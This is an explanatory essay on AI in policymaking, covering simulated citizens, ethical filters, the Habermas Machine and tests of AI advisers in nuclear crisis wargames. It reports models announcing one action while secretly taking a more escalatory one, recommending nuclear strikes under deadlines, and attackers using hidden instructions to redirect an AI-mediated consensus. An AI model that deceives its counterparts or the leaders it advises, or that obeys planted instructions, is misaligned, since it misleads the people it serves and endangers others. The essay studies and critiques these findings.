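Simulated people tend to be too alike. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most of the studies that measured variety found less of it in simulated people than in human populations. This can make a policy estimate badly wrong even when the average is right. Suppose families could cope with a school closure for eight weeks on average, with a standard deviation of three weeks. About 9% would then fail to cope for even four weeks. A simulation with the same average but half the spread would put that figure at 0.4%, missing most of the kind of families that British ministers overlooked in 2020.

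The variety that remains may come from stereotypes. A model trained on a lot of text about immigrants, but little by them, may write what others expect them to say. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that better data would not fully solve this, because past discrimination shaped the records too. For example, if immigrants avoided clinics because they feared arrest, a simulation that reproduced the clinics' records would show low demand, and a ministry might close some clinics.

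### Three preconditions

Luo and colleagues propose three rules for simulations that inform policy:

- Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Developers should check them against what those communities report, as well as against official data, and disclose what the model can't capture. Otherwise they should leave the group out of the simulation and record its absence prominently.
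- Do not simulate people without their participation. Communities should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model, and should be able to contest the interpretation afterwards.
- Do not simulate without accountability. The official record should name who commissioned, designed and validated the simulation, and the commissioner should not control the validation.

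Their main example of dual use, meaning that one tool can serve good and harmful ends, is a simulation of immigrants' behaviour. A government could use it to test which kinds of support help immigrants find work, housing and healthcare. Another could use it to learn how immigrants respond to different enforcement operations, so that it can deport as many as possible, and a more accurate simulation would help both governments.

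The preconditions guard against careless use better than hostile use. A government planning mass deportations will not invite immigrants to design the scenarios, and data that a community provided to improve a welfare model could later improve an enforcement model. Luo and colleagues hope that voluntary norms can work while the field is small, but preventing hostile use would require legal limits on who may hold such a model and for what purpose.

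Luo and colleagues would count any difference between the model's output and a community's reports as a failure of the model. That is debatable, because people are often wrong about what they would do, as the gap between belief and action in the climate experiment suggests. Leaving a group out of the simulation avoids a misleading result, but the policy's effect on that group then goes unexamined unless somebody studies it another way.

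### Exploration instead of prediction

Chen argues that officials should use such simulations to look for possibilities they had missed, rather than judge them by whether they predict correctly. Officials should vary the conditions and compare many runs, much as in robust decision making, and treat disagreement between runs as useful information. Chen's reasons are that policy problems have no settled definition and that a system that answers questions in fluent prose encourages officials to treat its answers as reliable forecasts.

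The stadium project supports part of this. Early versions of the simulation were wrong, and the officials' objections to them brought out knowledge that interviews had not. A simulation doesn't need to be accurate to suggest ideas that people then check by other means.

But exploration does not remove the validity problem. An official who concludes from a simulation that a new exit matters more than extra coordinators has still made a prediction. If the simulated people are too alike, the runs will also cover too narrow a range of possibilities and may miss the dangerous ones. Schelling could learn from an unrealistic model because its rules were visible, so he knew which assumption produced the result. Chen recognises that a language model's assumptions, by contrast, are hidden, and concedes that exploring can produce false confidence as easily as insight.

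One remedy is to confine the language model to a small part of the simulation. Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026), in *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, simulated 30 care-home residents using written rules. A language model assessed which residents were at risk of loneliness, and fixed formulas then adjusted the number of home visits, so anyone can trace why the policy changed. Average loneliness ended at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.69 when the language model set the policy itself. The researchers had no data from a real home, so these results are weak evidence of how real residents would respond.

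### Before the result enters a policy file

An official who receives a simulation result should ask for the following before filing it as evidence:

1. A statement of what the result is for. A list of possible reactions to investigate needs less support than a ranking of policies, and a ranking needs less than a number.
2. A test on a real change that the language model could not have read about, scored on the size of the effect and on what people did as well as what they said.
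3. A comparison with cheap alternatives, such as last year's figures, a simple statistical model, a panel of experts and a single question to one language model.
4. Results from several language models and several wordings of the prompt, including any runs that reversed the conclusion.
5. The spread of responses within each group, compared with real data, and a list of the groups that the simulation leaves out or represents badly.
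6. The names of those who paid for it, built it and validated it, and an account of which affected people took part and what they disputed. Luo and colleagues want developers to publish and update reports that cover much of this.
7. An assessment of what a hostile user could learn from the simulation, and a decision about who may keep it.
8. A date on which the result expires unless evidence from a pilot or from the policy itself supports it. Luo and colleagues warn that a provisional output can become the baseline against which developers calibrate later models, so the file should label every simulated figure as simulated.

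## Checking options against ethical and political values

Forecasts and simulations can estimate what each option would lead to, but they cannot determine which results are acceptable. Ethical validation is meant to build that judgement into the system, so that a leader sees only options that pass a check, or sees a warning beside those that do not.

Michael Haimes's 2025 essay, *AI-Driven Legislative Simulation & Inclusive Global Governance Argument*, is a typical proposal. A government would simulate each law before passing it, and "ethical validation filters" would flag laws that create injustice, inequality or human rights violations. Lawmakers would keep the final say at first, but over four phases AI would become "a fully integrated component of governance".

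### What the filter leaves open

Haimes does not explain whose standard of injustice the filter would apply. People disagree, for example, about whether taxing inherited wealth corrects an injustice or creates one. Haimes appeals to universal human rights standards, which are more definite because treaties list them, but courts and governments disagree about what those standards require.

The filter also needs a threshold. Most laws leave some group worse off relative to another, so a filter that flagged every increase in inequality would flag a large share of legislation. Even a good filter for rights violations would raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 bills would violate rights. If the filter catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, 98 of its 116 flags are mistakes. Officials would soon ignore it. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more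 violations, and somebody has to decide how many missed violations are tolerable.

Standards can also conflict. In March 2020, closing schools restricted children's right to education, and keeping them open endangered other people's right to life. A filter that flagged both options would be correct but wouldn't help ministers choose. AI could sometimes find the "win-win solutions" that Haimes suggests, but among options on a Pareto front, any gain on one goal means a loss on another.

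A designer could fill these gaps by turning some standards into fixed constraints, giving each option a weighted score, or combining the judgements of the people affected.

### Constraints and the EU's rights assessment

A constraint rules out any option that violates it, however well the option does on everything else. The ban on torture in human rights law works this way, with no exceptions even in war. Most rights are less absolute. For example, the European Convention on Human Rights lets a government restrict public assembly if the law allows it, the aim is legitimate and the restriction is necessary. An AI system can easily detect that a lockdown restricts assembly, but whether the restriction is necessary depends on how many infections it prevents and how much that matters. Applying most rights as constraints therefore still requires weighing benefits against harms.

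Uncertainty also makes absolute rules hard to apply. A rule against any policy that could lead to a child's death would exclude every option in an epidemic, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. The designers would have to choose another threshold, the maximum acceptable probability of such a death.

The European Union has legislated for a human procedure with a similar aim. Under its AI Act, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. Some banks and insurers must do the same. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists what the assessment has to contain:

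- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The organisation sends the results to a supervisory authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change.

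This procedure examines the use of an AI system, whereas Haimes's filter would examine a law. The Act's high-risk list covers areas such as employment, education, policing and migration, and a system that advised a cabinet on closing schools might well fall outside it. Article 27 requires an organisation to describe the risks, but not to abandon the system if they exceed some level. Its advantage over an automatic filter is that an identifiable organisation has to put its reasoning in writing, where others can challenge it.

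The duty has not yet taken effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, that postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use on that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

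The amendments also let organisations copy or cite relevant parts of the data protection assessments they already carry out. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut. For example, a welfare office might show that it stores applicants' records safely without checking whether its system wrongly rejects more single mothers than other applicants.

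Organisations may also lack the skills to assess risks to rights. FRA (2025), the EU's agency for fundamental rights, reports that many developers, sellers and users of AI in high-risk areas do not know how to do this systematically. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the assessment into five phases and is intended mainly for public authorities.

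### Weighted scores

A weighted score allows a loss on one goal to make up for a gain on another. The usual formula is

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ,

where *s*ᵢ is the option's score on goal *i*, from 0 to 1, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that goal. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose policy X scores 0.9 on growth and 0.3 on equality, and policy Y scores 0.6 and 0.7. If growth has weight *w* and equality has the rest, then

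*S*(X) = 0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.6*w*

*S*(Y) = 0.6*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*) = 0.7 − 0.1*w*.

X wins only if *w*, the weight on growth, is more than 4/7, or about 57%. With equal weights, Y wins by 0.65 to 0.60. With 60% of the weight on growth, X wins by 0.66 to 0.64. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the winner depends only on the weight.

The scale matters as much as the weight. Suppose a growth score of 1 stands for 3% growth a year, and an official changes that to 6%. The growth scores halve, to 0.45 for X and 0.30 for Y. With 60% of the weight still on growth, Y now wins by 0.46 to 0.39. Someone who wanted a different recommendation could get it without changing the published weights.

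Adding up scores can also hide a very bad result on one goal. With 80% of the weight on growth, a policy that scored 1 on growth and 0 on equality would beat X by 0.80 to 0.78. Designers can prevent this by also setting a constraint, such as a minimum score of 0.2 on equality.

The other drawback is that a system that shows ministers only the top-scoring policy can hide a compromise they might choose. For example, a compromise policy, M, might score 0.7 on growth and 0.5 on equality. Neither X nor Y is better than M on both goals, and a divided cabinet might well settle on it. But M never has the highest total, because Y beats it whenever growth has less than two thirds of the weight, and X beats it whenever growth has more than half.

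### The Habermas Machine

A system can also start from people's opinions on a question and look for a position they can all accept, instead of asking officials to set weights. Researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, built such a system and named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The researchers tested it with 5,734 people in the UK (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*).

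The machine does not check policies against a standard. It produces a statement of what a group has in common, which a government could then use to choose its standards. A typical session went like this:

1. About five people each privately wrote a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements from those paragraphs.
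3. A second model, called a personalised reward model, used each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the drafts with the widest support.
5. The people ranked the statements they were shown, and the same voting rule picked a winner from their real rankings.
6. They wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used these to draft revised statements, and the people voted again.

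For example, suppose the drafts are A (keep the voting age at 18), B (keep it at 18 but try 16 in local elections) and C (lower it to 16). Of five people, two rank them A, B, C. One ranks them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A. Three of the five prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins. If only first choices counted, B would come last with one vote.

The machine used the Schulze method, which picks the statement that beats every other one head to head, if one exists. Sometimes none does, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In that case, the method relies on the larger majorities. It also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

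#### Results

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group a mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority's view. None of the mediators were professionals, so the result is modest evidence about how the machine would compare with a skilled one. The machine's advantage in speed is clearer, since it took seconds and people took minutes.

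The criticisms improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version between 64% and 68% of the time, and a separate test suggested that this wasn't just because they had put more work into it.

People's opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80–20 scores 60 points. On average, the gap grew by about eight points. In one set of groups, the proportion of groups that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. Opinions did not converge in other groups, where people only read one another's opinions. A similar convergence seemed to occur when human mediators wrote the better statement, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

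Minorities gained more influence over the wording of the statements than over people's opinions. They made up 29% of an average divided group, and in an analysis of the text, their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But majorities grew more often than minorities did, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%.

Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population took part in a virtual citizens' assembly that met for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the statements caused these shifts. But the assembly heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may agree on a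 statement that repeats it.

#### Criticisms

*Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post about an article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, reports that Habermas thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion.

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but questions the nature of machine-generated agreement. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument, Habermas did not think people should organise deliberation around reaching consensus, so a system that optimises for consensus may undermine what he valued. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design gives humans a secondary role, because they write to the machine and vote but never talk to one another. Oleart and Palomo Hernández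 (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object more broadly to treating democracy's problems as technical ones.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who developed the machine, concede in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that private mediation may lose the trust and empathy that people build face to face, although it also frees them from social pressure. People may endorse the same statement without sharing an opinion, for example because it describes their disagreement fairly.

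*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers people's preferences instead of asking for them. Participants then vote on the statements themselves, which makes this less of a concern, but they can't vote for a draft that the machine discarded because it wrongly predicted they would dislike it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions may be less accurate for people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English.

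The machine has another weakness as an ethical check. Five taxpayers may agree on a policy that harms children, foreigners or others outside the group. Protecting those people requires a constraint that the group can't vote to remove.

#### Later work

Much of the later research is about fairness and scale. An earlier version of the system compared several ways of combining people's predicted ratings. Suppose five people would rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2, and another 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. A utilitarian rule, which counts everyone equally, picks the first because its average is higher (7.6 against 6.8). A rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls uses only the least satisfied person's rating and picks the second (6 against 2). Designers of a voting system therefore still have to choose between values. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) seeks voting rules that would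 guarantee minorities some influence in every possible discussion, rather than on average.

The experiments used small groups, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose a way to include many more people. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and then for all ten clusters together. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But this again means summarising summaries. If one person at each table holds a view and every table's statement omits it, the first round loses a view shared by 100 residents. The researchers say the approach still needs testing.

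Even then, each resident has to read, write and vote. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses this by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which makes the accuracy of the predictions much more important. Some people may not want to join in at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Manipulation is another risk. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies how attackers could use hidden instructions to redirect a consensus.

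### The values a model brings with it

A language model that scores options for fairness will have leanings of its own, whatever standards a government gives it. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes two relevant studies from 2024. Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 language models. Models that developers had trained to follow instructions and please users leaned left, while models without that training did not answer consistently. Fisher and colleagues had people discuss politics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, then divide a budget among four areas of government. People moved towards the model's position even when it conflicted with their own politics. Knowing more about AI reduced the effect but did not remove it.

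In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a method for testing whether their models treat opposing political views even-handedly. These tests are useful, but a model that politely discusses both sides of every issue could still favour some groups when it divides up money.

In April 2026, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas, and repeated each request six times. All four models gave far less to pensions than European governments do, and far more to housing and employment. The researchers suggest that the models reflect what people talk about, such as the housing crisis, rather than how governments spend money.

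Another possible explanation is that the prompt divided the 12 areas unevenly into 72 categories, including 11 for health but only five for pensions. The last column of the table shows what each area would receive if a model gave every category the same amount.

| Area | Usual share in Europe | Average of the four models | Equal split among 72 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 14–15% | 7% |
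| Health | 25–30% | 19% | 15% |
| Family | 8–10% | 6% | 8% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11% | 10% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 9% | 10% |

In all five areas, the models' average is closer to the equal split than to real budgets. GPT-4o gave pensions about 8%, almost exactly an equal share. The models also had to fund areas such as education and the environment, which account for little or none of the European figures, and this left less for everything else. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from the form the researchers asked the models to fill in. Researchers could test this by splitting pensions into ten categories and seeing whether their combined share rises. If it does, whoever draws up the list of categories has a large influence on the budget.

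Real spending isn't a moral standard either. Someone who thinks Spain neglects young people might prefer the models' budget, although a government can't simply cut pensions it has promised by law.

The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because every model received the same form. In Spain, Claude gave pensions 26% and GPT-4o gave them 8%. Country of origin did not predict the results, since the most similar pair was the American Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each gave both countries almost the same budget, although the prompt described the countries' different problems. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24% across six identical requests. A ministry that asked one model once would see none of this variation. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

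### Value capture

Even if a government chose its scores carefully, using them for years could change what its officials care about. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. A person or institution starts with rich and subtle values, adopts a simplified measure of them, usually a number, and comes to pursue the measure instead. In one of Nguyen's examples, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count.

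Suppose an education ministry wants its AI adviser to consider equality, and defines it by the gap in test results between rich and poor pupils. At first, everyone knows that equality also involves whether poor children feel they belong, and whether they can learn an instrument or see a counsellor. But the system ranks every proposal by its effect on the gap, so officials learn which proposals do well and stop writing the others. After five years, a minister who wants to know whether schools have become more equal looks up the gap. If it had narrowed, the ministry would record a success, even if the cause was that rich pupils' results got worse or that poor pupils gave up music for test practice.

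Value capture differs from gaming a target. A head teacher who excludes weak pupils before an exam knows that the school hasn't improved, whereas people under value capture sincerely believe that it has. A government could check for capture by asking its officials to describe a case in which the score went up but things got worse. If they can't think of one, the score has probably replaced the value it was meant to measure.

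Value capture also differs from an interested party setting the system's values. A finance minister who already favours policy X might set the weight of growth at 60%, then tell parliament that X passed an ethical validation. The minister's values haven't changed; he has used the system to make his preference look neutral. Mieras (2025), in *Navigating value tensions in the use of AI for policy preparation*, a master's thesis on Dutch ministries, warns that governments could use AI this way to legitimise policies that lack support. A company that trains the model could also bias it. Disclosing how the values were set and letting opponents contest them is a good defence against an interested party. It helps less against value capture, because there may be no hidden motive to expose and opponents may have come to rely on the same score.

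Simplified measures have benefits too. Even a crude measure of domestic violence might have helped the British officials who struggled to draw attention to it in 2020. A large government can't compare thousands of schools using detailed descriptions alone.

### Several scores, published weights and public choice

One response to these problems is to show ministers several separate scores without combining them. They would see that X is better for growth and Y is better for equality, and M would stay on the list. This prevents a hidden weight from deciding the matter, but it only partly addresses value capture, because each score is still a simplification. If there are 20 scores, ministers short of time will probably look at two or three, and so apply weights that nobody has written down.

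The weights are easier to challenge if the government publishes them along with the scales. Publishing the point at which the recommendation changes is even more useful. A statement such as "X is better if growth counts for more than 57%" lets ministers and voters see exactly what they disagree about. But published weights can make value capture worse, because every department then knows what to write to score well.

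The most democratic reply is to let the public choose the standards, but the method of combining their answers matters. Suppose five citizens would give growth weights of 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. The average is 0.54, so Y wins. If the last citizen exaggerates and says 1, the average rises to 0.58 and X wins. Exaggerating would not change the median, the middle answer, which stays at 0.50.

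Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe a case in which public involvement seems to have worked. In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating kidneys considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life they stood to gain. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it overlooked urgent cases. It took 20 years and many rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and others to produce a new formula, which weighed ten factors. Doctors and patients' groups widely praised it.

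A government can't spend even 20 days consulting the public once an epidemic has begun, but it could ask people beforehand how to weigh children's schooling against the lives of older people. People may change their minds when they see the consequences of their answers, so the government should also show them which policies their weights would select and let them revise the weights. A majority might still choose weights that sacrifice a minority, so public choice needs constraints that protect basic rights. The standards should also expire after a few years, so that officials and citizens have to reconsider whether the scores measure what they care about.

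## Testing an AI adviser in foreign-policy crises

A government can test an AI adviser on imaginary crises before relying on it in a real one, but crisis decisions are the hardest kind to test. Suppose a neighbouring state masses troops at the border and says they are on exercise. The neighbour has good reason to hide its intentions, so the adviser must work from evidence that may be deliberately misleading. Leaders may also have only hours to respond. Nobody can reliably judge the advice afterwards either. If the government gives way and no war follows, it will never learn whether standing firm would also have kept the peace.

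Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, write that governments pursue several goals at once, such as security, trade and their own political survival, so deciding what counts as success is partly political. Negotiators also have a practically unlimited range of moves, because they can change even the rules they are bargaining under.

The stakes are highest in decisions about nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have made some kind of commitment to leave the decision to use these weapons to humans. But a model could still influence that decision by summarising the intelligence or drafting the options. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American defence contracts for tools of this kind,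 including Thunderforge, which is meant to draft operations plans and test them in simulated wargames.

### The first wargames

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models escalated, in no predictable pattern. The worst was the only one not trained on human feedback. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

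The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China wargame that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

Elbaum and Panter reran Rivera's game in 2025 to see whether ordinary users could reduce escalation without retraining the model. They tried lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

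| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to reflect on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to reflect on de-escalation | 2.76 | **57%** |

Without any change, the countries took about six nuclear actions across ten simulations. With the de-escalation instruction, they took none.

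Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model is weak evidence for that conclusion, although they chose one with little safety training to make the test harder. A bigger problem is that the game did not measure whether countries achieved their aims. A country that gave in to every demand would have had an excellent score, but a government needs an adviser that can help it avoid war without giving in to a bluff.

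### Payne's nuclear crises

The most detailed crisis test so far came out in February 2026. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn:

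1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent's honesty and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced publicly what it would do, then privately chose an action. The two did not have to match.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and gave territory to the side that had escalated further.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that would make the action more severe than the model had chosen. The opponent could not tell that the added severity was accidental.

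The models used the gap between what they announced and what they did. When Claude chose a low level of escalation, it had announced roughly that level 84% of the time, but when it chose a middle level, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents had access to this record but did not adapt.

Payne reports that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, and 76% reached threats of strategic attack. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into full-scale war.

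The 95% figure probably overstates deliberate nuclear use. It counts every action from a limited strike upwards, and some of the higher actions are threats to destroy cities, which involve no strike at all. An accident could also turn a threat into a strike. (A different 95% appears in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). It refers to games in which both sides made at least a nuclear signal, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.)

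Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory when it arrived won. The results changed dramatically:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one 20-turn crisis, it mostly held back for 18 turns, then launched several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident escalated the strikes into full-scale war. Its opponent, Gemini, had identified GPT-5.2's pattern of often threatening more than it did, and had predicted a conventional attack. An adviser that relies on an opponent's past behaviour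 can be badly wrong in the same way, because a desperate opponent may act differently.

The models made no concessions in about 650 decisions, although eight of the 30 actions available to them were concessions, the smallest a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action they took was to return to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

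### What the game rewarded

Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they think any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules gave a player trying to win little reason to concede anything. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, so a side that conceded lost ground unless its opponent conceded as much. A game could end with a territorial victory, a surrender, mutual destruction or the last turn, but not with a signed agreement. Nuclear strikes wore down both armies, but the number of dead had no effect on who won.

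The briefings also encouraged escalation. Every scenario included a warning of grave consequences for backing down or losing. In one, the models read that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction" and that success required nuclear action. Two of the three full-scale wars happened in that scenario. The models were largely doing what their briefing urged, which is itself worrying because a real briefing may come from people who have already decided that force is necessary.

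The deadline results are harder to interpret because the games with deadlines also had different stories, as Payne acknowledges. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) separates the effect of a deadline from that of the story with a simpler experiment. Pairs of models chose between attacking and doing nothing, for up to ten rounds. A model did best by attacking an opponent who did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while being attacked. When the models did not know how many rounds there were, 65% of games ended in war. When they knew there were exactly ten, every game did. Letting the models exchange messages when the number of rounds was unknown reduced the share from 65% to 42.5%.

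Game theory predicts aggression when players know which round is last. If a game ends at round ten, neither side has future cooperation to protect in that round, so both do better by attacking. Both know this, so neither gains by holding back in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The models' aggression under deadlines therefore need not be a defect in their reasoning. But real deadlines are seldom final rounds, because a government that launches a nuclear strike to meet one still has to govern afterward. A better test would set a deadline and then continue for another 20 turns, so that the players face the consequences of their actions.

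No people played Payne's game, so nobody knows whether human leaders would have been more restrained under the same rules. The models don't treat nuclear war as normal in every context. When Li and colleagues questioned models about the real war in the Middle East in March 2026, the models answered that nuclear threats were plausible but the use of a nuclear weapon was highly unlikely.

Payne's percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear strikes to a real president. The change in GPT-5.2's behavior matters more, even though it was observed in few games. A ministry that had tested the model only on crises without deadlines would have concluded that it was too passive, with no warning of how it behaved when time was short.

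### The same question five times

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues published a benchmark that tested single decisions instead of whole games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied which country made the decision and added sentences to some scenarios, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

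In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Every model recommended using a nuclear weapon in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

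This looks far more reassuring than Payne's 95%, partly because it counts individual answers, while Payne's figure counts whole games. A small risk in each answer can add up to a large one over a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹).

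The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. The table shows how often all five answers to an escalation prompt matched, and how often they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

| Model | All five the same | Nuclear and non-nuclear mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
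| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | **43%** | **24%** |

Suppose an AI adviser recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs for a given crisis and a conventional threat in the rest. A president who asks once will probably see a confident case for the conventional threat, with no sign that the model sometimes recommends the other. If the defence and foreign ministers each ask once, there is a 32% chance that they will get different advice. An official who wants a nuclear threat considered can keep asking until the model recommends one, then show only that answer. Ten attempts would produce at least one such recommendation 89% of the time.

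The obvious remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance, keep them all and show the leader how many runs recommended each option. Lowering the model's temperature would make the answers more alike, but it would hide how close the model had been to recommending something else. Some inconsistency is reasonable when two options are almost equally good. Human experts disagree too, but the benchmark has no human answers, so it cannot show whether they would be more consistent than the model.

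Consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended no escalation most often, but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%). Perfect consistency would also make an adviser predictable, since a rival government with the same commercial model could query it to learn its likely recommendations and plan accordingly.

The models' recommendations also varied by country. On average, they recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when North Korea was making the decision and 10% when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and good advice might differ too. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It did not significantly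 change the rate for the other models.

Other studies have found similar effects. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) reports 3,604 simulated games about American pressure on Denmark over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenlanders' right to self-determination brought escalation almost back to its usual level. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The person who writes a leader's prompt therefore has some control over the advice the leader receives.

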